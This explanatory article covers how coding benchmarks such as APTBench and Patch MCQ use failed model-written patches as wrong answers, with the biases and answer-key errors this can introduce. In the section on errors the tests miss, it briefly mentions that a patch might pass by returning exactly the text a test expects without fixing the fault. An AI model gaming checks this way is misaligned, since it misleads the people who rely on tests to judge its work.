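# Failed model-written patches as wrong answers in coding benchmarks

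## Background: how failed patches become wrong answers

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to measure and compare language models. Most require a model to write code, but a smaller group is multiple-choice. In these, the model receives a report of a fault in a real program and several proposed repairs, and has to pick the repair that works. The wrong repairs are other language models' failed attempts to fix the same fault.

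A fault in Sphinx makes a good example. Sphinx is a program that turns the notes programmers leave in their code into pages of documentation. One of its settings controls the layout of parameter lists (a parameter is an input that a function accepts). A user reported that lists under the heading "Other Parameters" came out in the wrong format when the setting was on. Imagine a question that shows this report, the file with the faulty code, and four repairs:

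- A. Check the setting. If it is on, use the new layout for "Other Parameters"; if it is off, keep the old one.
- B. Use the new layout for "Other Parameters" every time.
- C. Check the setting, but use the new layout when it is off.
- D. Change the layout of ordinary parameters and leave "Other Parameters" alone.

Sphinx's developers adopted option A. Option B is a real attempt by SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues trained for this kind of task in *SWE-bench* (2023). SWE-Llama edited the right function in the right file, but its code skipped the check and failed the project's tests. Options C and D are similar but invented, because *SWE-bench* prints only one failed attempt at this fault. In a real question, each option would be a block of code, and the reader would have to work out from it what the summaries above state.

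### Issues, patches and tests

Sphinx's developers keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store projects and work on them together. A project's stored files are called its repository. The user's report is an issue, a ticket that describes a bug or requests a feature.

A patch is a set of edits to a repository that a computer can apply automatically. It lists the files to change and the lines to remove and add in each. A fix patch changes the program, while a test patch adds or changes tests. Outside contributors usually send both in one pull request, which the project's maintainers review and, if they approve it, merge into the official code.

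The test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the project and compare the result with what the developers expect. One of Sphinx's tests generates documentation with the layout setting off and compares it with the correct text. With SWE-Llama's patch, the two did not match and the test failed, because the patched code behaved as if the setting were always on.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

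Jimenez and colleagues turned this routine into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They split each pull request into a test patch, which contains the edits to test files, and a gold patch, which contains everything else. The gold patch is the developers' own fix and serves as the reference solution. They then ran the tests with and without the gold patch and removed every task in which no test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests call a function that the gold patch introduces, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. These filters left 2,294 tasks.

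The model gets the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch. As Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain, the gold patch and the test patch stay out of its sight. A script then restores the old code, adds the developers' test patch, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. Two lists matter at this point:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in. They check whether the patch repairs the reported fault.
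- Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and must go on passing. They check whether the patch breaks anything else.

The model gets credit only if every test on both lists passes. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so typically only one test checks that the fault is gone.

This all-or-nothing rule treats very different failures alike. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 patches by Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, by their test results. Only 110 resolved the issue. Of the 968 failures, 471 had no effect that the tests could detect: they made no fail-to-pass test pass and broke nothing. Another 436 also made no fail-to-pass test pass, and broke something that had worked. In 26 cases the patch made all the fail-to-pass tests pass but failed a pass-to-pass test, and 35 more patches made only some of the fail-to-pass tests pass. A benchmark builder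 who collects failed patches may pick up any of these, and a patch that does nothing is presumably a different sort of wrong answer from one that repairs the fault but breaks something else.

SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 SWE-bench tasks chosen to be more self-contained, with a focus on bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear issue descriptions and fair tests.

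### The matching rule for test patches

Some questions offer test patches instead of fixes. The model reads the issue and has to pick the test that would have exposed the fault. In these questions, the developers' fix is used to check the test, rather than the other way around.

In *SWE-Tester*, Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) count a set of tests as reproducing an issue if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, and no test in the set fails on the fixed code. The Sphinx example shows why both conditions are necessary. A test that generates an "Other Parameters" list with the setting off passes before and after the fix, so it does not exercise the fault. A test with a misspelled function name fails before and after the fix because of the misspelling. The right test switches the setting on and compares the list with the correct layout.

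Writing a test that reproduces a bug seems to be a separate skill from fixing the bug. Soni and colleagues cite earlier work that found no correlation between a language model's ability to do one and its ability to do the other.

### Why benchmark builders want multiple choice

SWE-bench grades patches by running them, but some of the models that researchers most want to measure cannot take this test. That is the main reason to turn its tasks into an exam.

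Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and to work as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps by issuing commands and reading what comes back. Post-training is expensive, so a company would like to know beforehand which base model is worth the expense. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) want to know this even earlier, while there is still time to change the mix of pre-training data.

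The obvious approach is to run the base model on SWE-bench and count the issues it resolves. In *Before They Can Solve*, a team led by the chip company NVIDIA (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified from start to finish and compared the results with the scores of the same model families after post-training.

| Model family | Base model, issues resolved | After post-training |
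|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.0% | 38.8% |

Five of the six base models resolved nothing, so a company choosing among the six could not tell those five apart. The one positive score, from Qwen, would mislead the company, because the Qwen family ranks only fourth after post-training. Yu and colleagues conjecture, reasonably, that the Qwen base model was trained on more agent-style text than the others.

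The zeros are weak evidence of whether these models understand code. An agent program accepts commands only in a strict format, and base models haven't been trained to follow one. Yu and colleagues gave one base model the transcript of an agent's work, cut off where the next command should begin. In 47.9% of its attempts, the model continued in ordinary prose. More than half of those attempts went on to make up the computer's reply or the user's next message, which is a plausible way to continue a transcript but doesn't help fix the bug. In a separate trial, Yu and colleagues supplied the opening characters of the command, and the share of usable commands rose from 27% to 50%. Brand and Denain found that some post-trained models also failed tasks because they could not call the tools in the set-up.

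The other reason is that full agent runs are slow and expensive. Each one needs a working copy of the repository, many calls to the model and a run of the test suite at the end, and a benchmark can have hundreds of tasks. Jimenez and colleagues mention the time and money involved when they introduce the Lite subset. In the NVIDIA team's own pipeline, capacity to run tests was scarcer than capacity to run models.

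With multiple choice, the builders run the tests once, when they make the questions, and don't need to run them again to score a model. The format also suits base models, which work by continuing text. The prompts that Qin and colleagues use contain three solved examples, the new issue and its options, and the unfinished line "The correct patch to the issue is (". The most likely next token is a letter. Yu and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D and take the highest. In the simplest version, the model answers each question with a single prediction and never has to issue a command.

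The drawback of the multiple-choice format is that a model can gain points by guessing. Random guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right on average, which is called the chance level. On a set of 200 questions, a pure guesser will score between about 19% and 31% in roughly 95% of attempts. A model that has to write its own patch gains little from guessing, because random edits almost never repair a program.

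### Why failed patches make attractive distractors

Exam writers call a wrong option a distractor. A useful distractor must be wrong but tempting to someone who doesn't know the answer. Writing thousands of them by hand would be a lot of work. The average SWE-bench repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the writer would need to understand enough of it to invent several believable mistakes for every issue.

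An easier method is to have a language model introduce errors into the correct answer. Qin and colleagues do this for a different type of question, about installing software. Their model deletes a necessary step, shuffles the steps or inserts a harmful one. However, changes made this way may be easy to spot.

Failed patches avoid much of this trouble. They take little work to collect, because models produce many of them whenever somebody runs them on the benchmark. In the first SWE-bench experiments, the best model resolved 1.96% of the issues. Models also produce many failed test patches. Before special training, four of the five open models that Soni and colleagues tried reproduced fewer than 1.5% of issues. Failed patches are also realistic, because each contains a mistake that a model made on that issue. SWE-Llama's Sphinx patch is a better distractor than most people would think up,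 because it changes the right function and gets a single setting wrong.

The main appeal of failed patches to benchmark builders seems to be that they come labelled as wrong. A verifier (the tests and scripts that accept or reject a patch) has already run the code, so no person or model has to judge whether it is wrong. Both benchmarks central to this subject, APTBench and the NVIDIA team's Patch MCQ, get their wrong patches this way.

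### Three doubts

A failed patch is one that the verifier rejected. Benchmark builders enter it in the answer key as a wrong answer, but a rejected patch is not necessarily wrong. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's account of how it runs that benchmark, warns that a conceptually correct change can count as a failure. If such a patch is used as a distractor, the question has two right answers but gives credit for only one. The answer key's reliability therefore depends on how often this happens and on whether the gold patch or gold test is always correct.

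The results may also depend on the choice of generators, the models whose failed patches supply the distractors. The errors in those patches may be obvious if the generator is weak and subtle if it is strong. An evaluated model that resembles a generator might be especially likely to choose that generator's wrong patches, because it tends to make the same mistakes. An issue that every generator solves yields no failed patches, so it drops out of the exam even if it would have been informative. Any of these effects could produce selection bias, a distortion that comes from keeping or dropping material according to how particular models behaved. A ranking of models might then partly reflect which generators were used.

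Low scores are also hard to interpret. If a base model gets 28% on four-option questions, it may be unable to tell correct code from incorrect code, which is the ability the exam is supposed to measure. But a faulty answer key would also lower the score of a model that reads code well, and so might a question that omits a necessary file or a prompt so long that the model loses track of the options. The score is valid only to the extent that it reflects the ability to judge code, and the score alone doesn't show which of these causes produced it.

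## How two benchmarks build the questions

Researchers at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University released APTBench in October 2025, and the NVIDIA team released Patch MCQ a year later. A "wrong" answer means something slightly different in each benchmark because an option in APTBench is a complete patch, while an option in Patch MCQ is a single action from the middle of an agent's work.

### APTBench: complete patches

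Patch questions make up about a fifth of APTBench. Qin and colleagues wrote 3,727 questions about software engineering and 2,255 about research on the web. Among the software questions, 232 ask for the right fix patch and 1,060 ask for the right test patch. The other software questions cover skills such as installing a program or finding the faulty lines in a file.

All the patch questions come from the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. One task concerns Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy can join small mathematical models into larger ones, and one of its functions works out which outputs of the joined model depend on which inputs. A user noticed that the function reported false dependencies for some models. It should have copied a small table of dependencies into a larger one, but it filled the space with 1s instead. The documentation of EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks,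 includes the task and the developers' fix, which only replaces `1` with `right`, the name of the small table.

To make a Fix Patch question from a task like this, Qin and colleagues take four steps:

1. They give several language models the issue and the faulty file, and ask each one for a fix patch.
2. They run the tests on every patch.
3. They keep the patches that fail and use them as distractors.
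4. They add the developers' gold patch as the correct answer.

Each generator's prompt includes the file that needs editing (SWE-bench calls this the oracle setting), so the model, unlike a developer, doesn't have to search for it among hundreds of others. This probably makes the distractors more tempting, since a patch to an unrelated file would be easy to dismiss. The gold patch needs no further checking at this stage because it has already passed SWE-bench's filters.

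Three invented examples for the Astropy bug show how close the options can be. One failed patch might fill the space with 0s, another might copy the right table into the wrong rows, and a third might rewrite the code for the neighbouring table without changing the faulty line. The faulty line and the correct one differ by a word, so a model that only recognises the right file and function has no way to choose.

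Qin and colleagues build the Test Patch questions in much the same way. Several models read the issue and write tests meant to reproduce the bug. Tests that don't reproduce it become distractors, and the developers' own test patch is the correct answer. In the Astropy case, a useful test would combine library models whose dependencies are known and compare the function's output with the correct table. A distractor might do the same with a simpler combination that the bug doesn't affect.

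It is not clear how strictly Qin and colleagues define "reproduce". Under Soni and colleagues' matching rule, a test that crashes because of a typing error would become a distractor, probably one that is easy to rule out. If Qin and colleagues ran the tests only on the old code, the crash would look like a successful reproduction, and the broken test would be left out of the exam. The two rules would then produce exams of different difficulty from the same model-written tests.

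### Gaps in the APTBench paper

Qin and colleagues describe this procedure in a few sentences and leave out several details that affect how to read the scores.

The most important omission is which models wrote the patches. Qin and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the models behind some of their web-research questions, but for patches they mention only "multiple LLMs". They then evaluate the base version of DeepSeek-V3, among others. Readers can't tell whether a DeepSeek model wrote some of the wrong answers.

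They don't give the number of options in a patch question either, but it is probably four. The questions about finding faulty lines have one correct snippet and three wrong ones, and the weakest models score close to 25% on the patch questions, about what they would get by guessing among four options.

They also don't report how many questions share an issue. SWE-bench Lite has only 300 issues, so the 1,060 Test Patch questions must average at least 3.5 per issue, while the 232 Fix Patch questions could each come from a different one. Test Patch questions that share an issue presumably pair the same correct test with different sets of failed ones.

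This overlap makes the scores less precise, because a model that recognises the correct test for one issue will probably get most of that issue's questions right. With 1,060 unrelated questions, a score of 25% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If a model got either all or none of each issue's questions right, the margin would be nearly 5 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, so small gaps between models on this set are not worth much attention.

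Duplicate patches are another possible problem, and Qin and colleagues don't mention removing them. Two models may well make the same mistake, especially when the fix is as small as Astropy's. If two options are identical, a test-taker can rule out both, since only one option should be correct. In a question with four options, that raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%.

Some patches fail before they are fully tested. A patch may have a formatting error that prevents it from being applied, or the testing machine may run out of memory. The formatting error comes from the generator, but it may make the distractor too easy to spot. The memory problem has nothing to do with the patch, so if the builders count it as a failure, a correct patch can enter the answer key as a wrong answer. Qin and colleagues don't explain how they handled either case.

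It's also unclear how much code the evaluated model receives. The Fix Patch prompt has slots for the issue and the choices, but none for the faulty file. The prompt for finding faulty lines has the same two slots, yet Qin and colleagues state that those questions include the relevant files, so the file may be inside the "issue" slot. If it isn't, the generators had more information when they wrote the wrong answers than the evaluated model has when it judges them. For the Astropy bug, the model would receive the edited line and perhaps a few lines around it, and would have to guess what the rest of the function does.

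Two later benchmarks, both from October 2026, document their failed patches more fully. They use the patches to grade software tests, on the principle that a good set of tests should reject them. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) has 54,830 failing patches for 619 tasks. It lists the models that wrote them, reruns the official tests on every patch and removes near-duplicates. *TestPrism* (2026) discards empty patches and exact duplicates, checks that each remaining patch applies, and records where it came from. It also states openly that a patch counts as invalid if any check fails, "regardless of its intended correctness".

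### Patch MCQ: one action in a longer run

Patch MCQ starts from a record of an agent at work. On the Astropy bug, a successful run might go like this:

1. Search the repository for the function.
2. Open the file.
3. Edit a related function, on a wrong guess.
4. Run the user's example and get the same wrong result.
5. Replace `1` with `right`.
6. Add a comment about the change.

The tests fail after step 3 and pass after step 5, which Yu and colleagues call the decisive step. To make a question, they cut the record off just before that step and offer four possible next actions. One is the agent's actual action, and the other three are actions by other models that left the tests failing.

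The successful runs come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks in the style of company software, and DeepSWE has newly written tasks in several programming languages. All three models used mini-swe-agent, a simple program that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Yu and colleagues gave the agents only the problem statement, without the hints that come with some tasks.

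### Finding the decisive step

Yu and colleagues find the decisive step by replaying the run. They start a fresh copy of the repository, repeat the recorded commands up to a chosen step, collect all the edits so far into one patch, and run the task's tests on it.

In symbols, let C be the set of steps that change code. Let P(T) be the combined patch after step T, and let V be the verifier, which gives 1 for a patch that passes and 0 for one that fails. The decisive step D is

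D = min { T ∈ C : V(P(T)) = 1 }

This is the earliest code-changing step after which the tests pass. In the Astropy run, C contains steps 3, 5 and 6. V is 0 after step 3 and 1 after steps 5 and 6, so D is 5. If k is the action that the agent took at this step, then

V(P(D − 1)) = 0 and V(P(D − 1) + k) = 1

where the plus sign means "apply this action on top of the earlier edits". The code fails without k and passes with it, which is why Yu and colleagues take k as the correct answer.

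They choose this step because it has a clearer right answer than the earlier or later ones. Before step 5, none of the agent's actions makes the tests pass, so a model that agrees with them may only be imitating the agent's habits. After step 5, the agent may do things that have little to do with the bug, such as adding a comment.

Yu and colleagues use binary search to avoid running the tests after every edit. They first test the final code and discard the run if the code fails. Otherwise, they test the code at the midpoint and continue in whichever half must contain the change from failing to passing. For a run with 16 edits, this means testing the code about four more times.

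The binary search assumes that once the tests pass, they keep passing. If an agent fixes the bug, accidentally undoes the fix and then restores it, the search may find the restoration instead of the original fix. This shouldn't make the answer key wrong, because the search still ends at an edit with tests failing just before it and passing just after.

### Choosing the wrong actions

For the distractors, Yu and colleagues show other models the same record up to the decisive step and ask for the next action. They apply each proposed action to the code as the agent had left it, run the tests and keep the actions that fail. If Y is the set of proposed actions, the distractor set W is

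W = { y ∈ Y : V(P(D − 1) + y) = 0 }

Every action in W starts from the same code as the correct action and is run against the same tests. In the Astropy example, all four options would start from code that still contains the mistaken edit from step 3.

Under this definition, an action is a wrong answer unless it completes the repair by itself. Suppose a bug needs changes in two files, and the successful agent made both with one command. Another model might correctly edit one file and intend to edit the other next. The tests would still fail, so this sensible first step would count as a wrong answer. Taken literally, the formula also counts an action that only opens a file as a wrong answer, because the code is unchanged and still fails. Yu and colleagues describe the distractors as alternative edits, which suggests that they exclude such actions, but the formula does not.

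Yu and colleagues ask for the action that resolves the task, so the answer key is consistent with the question. But a model that picks a good first half of a repair may still have read the code correctly. APTBench avoids this problem because its generators had to submit whole patches.

### The models that wrote the options

Yu and colleagues name seven models that wrote distractors:

- Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic
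- GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI
- Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google
- GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai

This list follows the word "including", so there may be others. None of the seven is among the three models that wrote the correct answers, although both groups include Claude and GPT models. A model might therefore learn to recognise an author's style and use it as a clue. The problem is starker in APTBench, where people wrote the correct answers and models wrote all the wrong ones.

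Some of the evaluated models belong to the same families as the models that wrote the answers. Yu and colleagues test ten base models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5-Air. If models favor code that resembles their own, Kimi K2 might score higher because Kimi K3 wrote correct answers, while GLM-4.5-Air might score lower because GLM-5.2 wrote wrong ones. The way the questions are built doesn't rule this out, but other researchers can test for it because the model names are public.

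### The two question sets

The main results come from two sets of four-option questions. One has 756 questions from 392 DeepSWE instances, with at most two per instance. The other has 576 questions from 249 SWE-bench Verified instances, about 2.3 per instance. Yu and colleagues also use questions from SWE-bench Pro in a smaller experiment.

The exam leaves out half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A task is excluded if no agent solves it, because it then has no correct answer, or if the other models produce too few failed actions to serve as distractors. Yu and colleagues also drop records that are too long for a model to take in at once, and they acknowledge that this removes the tasks that agents explored most.

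Repeated entries are removed from the SWE-bench Verified set by matching on source, task, step and attempt. This would catch a record that entered the collection twice but would not, by itself, catch the same wrong edit written independently by two models. The options are also balanced in length and rotated in order, so that a model can't score well by always picking the longest option or the letter A.

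### Failed code and failed equipment

Yu and colleagues are much more explicit than Qin and colleagues about infrastructure errors, which are faults in the testing setup. They give each test run one of three results: the patch passed, the patch failed, or the verifier could not run. They discard trials where the verifier could not run instead of counting them as failures.

Some of these faults are easy to cause by accident. Between runs, the builders have to remove the previous model's edits. If they do this by deleting every file the project doesn't track, they also delete compiled files that some repositories need. Python then can't load the program, and every patch fails, including the developers' own. Yu and colleagues use a cleaning command that leaves those files in place.

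A replay can also go wrong less noticeably, when it issues a different command from the one in the agent's record. The code on the computer then no longer matches the history that the next model reads. Yu and colleagues stop the replay with an error when this happens, because continuing would produce believable but wrong results.

Yu and colleagues also describe a fault that the three results would not have caught. In a related experiment, base models had to continue an agent's run themselves. When too many requests reached the server at once, it returned nothing, and the system submitted the agent's unfinished code as the model's attempt. The tests ran normally and rejected it. One model scored zero under these conditions and 34.7% when they reran it on a server that wasn't overloaded. They now limit the number of requests and delete the empty attempts. The fault affected the scoring of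 models, not the choice of distractors, but it shows that an equipment fault can look just like a model's mistake.

### The constructions side by side

| | APTBench | Patch MCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the correct answer | The project's developers | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3 |
| Authors of the distractors | Several unnamed models | Seven named models, possibly others |
| Code that the builders ran | Complete patches | Single actions on top of the agent's earlier edits |
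| Context for the evaluated model | The issue, and possibly the faulty file | The record of the agent's run up to the decisive step |
| Treatment of infrastructure errors | No stated procedure | Separate result; the trial doesn't count |

Patch MCQ's wrong answers are better documented. Its builders name most, and possibly all, of the models that wrote them, start every option from the same code, and separate equipment faults from real failures. They built it partly because their audit of APTBench found many questions without a single right answer.

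The comparison is less one-sided for the correct answers. A gold patch passed the tests and also satisfied the project's maintainers, who merged it and could have objected if it worked only by luck. The correct action in Patch MCQ only had to pass the tests. If those tests miss something, the answer key may count a patch as correct even though it doesn't do what the issue requires.

Patch MCQ also gives the evaluated model the files that the agent opened, the errors it ran into and the edits it tried. This context makes the prompt long, but it provides far more information than an issue alone and brings the question closer to an agent's real work.

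### Failed solutions in code search

Benchmark builders have also begun to use failed code outside multiple choice. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to code search, in which a system ranks a large collection of programs by how well they match a description or a piece of code.

Xue and colleagues rewrote 342 programming-contest problems and had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, try to solve them in five programming languages. Of the 3,414 resulting programs, 1,065 passed every test. The other 2,349 stayed in the collection as hard negatives, which in search research are items that look relevant but aren't. A search system loses points if it ranks a failed solution above a correct one.

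Xue and colleagues tested 11 systems on finding code from a description. They looked at searches in which a correct and a failed solution to the same problem both reached the top ten. Each system ranked a failed solution above all the correct ones in more than 55% of these searches.

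## What selecting wrong answers by failure does in theory

Ideally, a benchmark builder would draw distractors from all the wrong patches that models write. In practice, the builder draws them from the patches that the verifier rejects, which is a different group:

| | Verifier rejects the patch | Verifier accepts the patch |
|---|---|---|
| **The patch is wrong** | Becomes a distractor | Never becomes a distractor |
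| **The patch is right** | Becomes a distractor by mistake | Never becomes a distractor |

Only an audit can show how often correct patches are used as wrong answers. But even with a perfect answer key, choosing wrong answers from failed patches would affect the exam in ways that simple arithmetic can show.

### A formula for the pool of wrong answers

How often each kind of mistake turns up among the distractors depends on the models that made the attempts. Suppose several generators attempt the same issue and the builder picks a distractor at random from all the failures. The chance of picking a particular patch is

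d(y | x) = Σ_g s_g(x) · q_g(y | x)

where each generator's share of the failures is

s_g(x) = a_g · (1 − p_g(x)) / Σ_h a_h · (1 − p_h(x))

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the issue, and y is a patch.
- d(y | x) is the chance that the distractor is y.
- g is a generator, and Σ_g adds up the results for all generators. The h in the second formula also runs over all of them.
- a_g is the share of all attempts that generator g makes.
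- p_g(x) is g's pass rate, the chance that one of its attempts at issue x passes the tests. Its failure rate is 1 − p_g(x).
- q_g(y | x) is the chance that a failed patch by g on this issue is y.
- s_g(x) is the share of the issue's failed patches that g wrote.

This is a weighted mixture of each generator's typical mistakes. A generator contributes more of them if it makes more attempts or fails more often. The formula assumes that the builder doesn't remove duplicates or select patches for their length or style, either of which would change the mixture.

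### Weak generators supply most of the wrong answers

If one model solves 30% of the issues and another solves 80%, and each makes 100 attempts, the weaker model fails 70 times and the stronger one 20 times. The weaker model therefore produces 78% of the failures. If these rates held on every issue, about 47% of questions with three distractors would contain no patch from the stronger model.

The imbalance is larger on easy issues. If the weaker model solves an issue half the time and the stronger one 95% of the time, the weaker model writes 91% of the failed patches. On a hard issue, where the weaker model passes 5% of the time and the stronger one 20%, the weaker model writes only 54%.

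This probably makes the exam easier, because weak models' mistakes tend to be easier to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covered only problems that every solution-writing model got wrong at least once, so the gap is unlikely to come from the weak model failing on easier problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

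If the same rates applied to patches, Qwen2.5-72B would reject 57% of the wrong patches in the lopsided pool above, but only about 43% in a pool with equal numbers from each generator. This is only an illustration, since Zhou and colleagues didn't test code and their models judged one solution at a time instead of choosing among four.

A builder could even out the pool by giving the stronger model 3.5 times as many attempts, but this would require more test runs. Taking a fixed number of failures from each model would also work, but it would exclude every issue that the stronger model always solves. In either case, to understand what is in the pool, readers need to know both which models generated the distractors and how many each one wrote.

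### Easy issues drop out

A four-option question needs three wrong patches. If the builder collects n independent attempts at an issue, and each fails with probability f, the chance of getting at least three failures is

Σ (k = 3 to n) C(n, k) · f^k · (1 − f)^(n − k)

where k is the number of failures and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts fail. With eight attempts, the results are:

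| Share of attempts that solve the issue | Chance that the issue yields a question |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.04 |

With 32 attempts instead of eight, the chance of getting at least three failures on an issue that models solve 90% of the time rises from 0.04 to 0.63. Removing duplicates lowers the chances, because the three failures then have to be different.

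A generator's average pass rate isn't enough to predict which issues survive. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of its attempts overall. If it has an 80% chance on every issue, about a fifth of the issues qualify, and which ones is random. If it always solves 80 issues out of 100 and never solves the other 20, a fifth also qualify, but the exam consists entirely of issues that this model can't solve. Real models are probably somewhere in between.

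APTBench's question counts fit this pattern. From SWE-bench Lite's 300 issues, Qin and colleagues made 283 questions about locating the faulty code but only 232 Fix Patch questions. The locating questions don't require failed patches. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and another filter may have caused it. Patch MCQ also leaves out the hardest issues, which no agent solves.

Losing easy issues does little harm if every evaluated model would have answered them correctly. But the weakest base models score close to chance, and easy issues may be the only ones on which they differ. Zhou and colleagues found that models recognise correct solutions more reliably when the problem is easy. The judging models often worked out their own answer and compared it with the solution they were judging, which fails when they can't solve the problem themselves. On hard problems, the judge had made a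 mistake in its own working for 39.1% of the correct solutions it rejected.

The exam also changes as generators improve. Rerunning the same procedure on the same issues with next year's models would probably produce fewer, harder questions.

### Errors that the tests miss

A plausible but wrong patch passes the available tests without doing what the issue requires. It can't become a distractor, because distractors are selected from patches that fail those tests.

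Suppose models make 100 attempts at the Sphinx fault and 40 are wrong. If 30 of the wrong patches fail the tests, the builder has 30 possible distractors. The other ten pass, so they are left out. One of the ten might check the layout setting correctly but garble any parameter that has no description, and still pass because no test includes such a parameter. That patch would make a very good distractor, since a model would have to read the code closely to reject it.

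The missing errors can also increase the weak generators' share of the distractors. In the earlier example, the stronger model failed the tests 20 times and the weaker one 70 times. Suppose the stronger model was actually wrong 30 times and the weaker one 75 times. The weaker model then wrote 71% of the wrong patches but supplies 78% of the distractors, because more of the stronger model's wrong patches passed the tests.

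Some wrong patches that pass the tests are easy for a reader to spot. For example, a patch might return the exact text that the test expects without repairing anything. The pool of wrong answers therefore excludes some crude errors as well as subtle ones. How much this matters depends on how many wrong patches pass the tests, which audits have measured.

### When a generator takes the exam

Imagine two models, A and B, that attempt the same 100 issues. Each fails on 30, and 15 of those failures are on the same issues. The builder makes one question from each of A's 30 failures, with A's failed patch among the options, and then gives the exam to both models. Assume that:

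- a model that failed on an issue still prefers its own wrong patch to the correct one;
- on the 15 issues that both models failed, they wrote the same wrong patch;
- a model that solved an issue recognises the correct patch.

A gets every question wrong, because its own favorite mistake is always on offer. B gets 15 wrong, on the shared failures, and the other 15 right. A scores 0 out of 30 and B scores 15 out of 30, although each solved 70 of the 100 issues. The result depends entirely on whose failures the builder uses:

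| Source of the questions | Number of questions | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's failures | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| B's failures | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Both models' failures | 45 | 15 | 15 |

The assumptions are extreme, but milder ones give the same kind of result. If a model picks its own wrong patch only half the time and otherwise picks the right one, the expected number of correct answers on A's failures is 15 for A and 22.5 for B. The handicap would mostly disappear if A's failures were bad luck, since A would then usually pick the correct patch when shown it. It could be larger if A and B made different mistakes on the shared issues, because B's own patch would no longer be among the options.

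Using both models' failures makes the comparison between A and B fair, but it may favor a model that supplied none of them. Suppose a third model, C, also fails on 30 of the 100 issues, shares 15 failures with A and 15 with B, and makes the same mistakes as they do on those issues. C scores between 15 and 30 out of 45, depending on how many issues all three models fail, so it could get twice A's score without being any better at fixing bugs.

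Experiments are needed to tell whether the handicap extends to related models, such as the two GLM models in Patch MCQ. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that in language-understanding tests, questions selected to make one model fail could be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained model.

### The case from educational testing

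Teachers were basing wrong options on real mistakes long before language models existed. *A review of multiple-choice item-writing guidelines for classroom assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) includes the guideline "Use typical errors of students to write your distractors". The reasoning is that these wrong answers will attract students who have the matching misunderstanding but not those who understand the subject.

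Scheponik, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing to Generate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Assessments*, tried a procedure similar to collecting failed patches. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, several questions about cybersecurity and digital logic, and collected about 180 free-form answers. They then grouped similar answers and wrote one distractor for each of the four most frequent groups. A mistake that only one person made would be unlikely to become a distractor. Selection by failure doesn't require an error to be common, so a patch with a rare error can become a distractor as easily as one with a common misunderstanding.

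Wind and Gale (2015) note in *Diagnostic Opportunities Using Rasch* that exam writers more often use distractors they merely consider plausible than ones based on evidence of students' misconceptions.

Testing specialists also check distractors after people have taken the exam, which is called distractor analysis. *Distractor Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests* (Haberman, Liu and Lee, 2019) describes it as routine in educational assessment. *Developing, Analyzing, and Using Distractors for Multiple-Choice Tests in Education* (2017), a comprehensive review of research on distractors, is a standard reference.

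The analysis measures how many examinees choose each wrong option and how able those examinees are. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009) counted a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 5% of examinees chose it, or if stronger examinees were more likely to choose it than weaker ones. They applied this rule to 514 three-distractor questions from nursing exams at a university in Hong Kong and found that 12.3% of the questions had no functioning distractors.

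*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* recommends dividing examinees into thirds by total score to account for ability. In a good question, everyone in the top third picks the correct answer, about half of the middle third do, and few or none of the bottom third do. If 40% of the top third choose option C, compared with 10% of the bottom third, option C may be a correct answer that the answer key counts as wrong. Benchmark developers could use the same comparison as an easy way to find failed patches worth rechecking.

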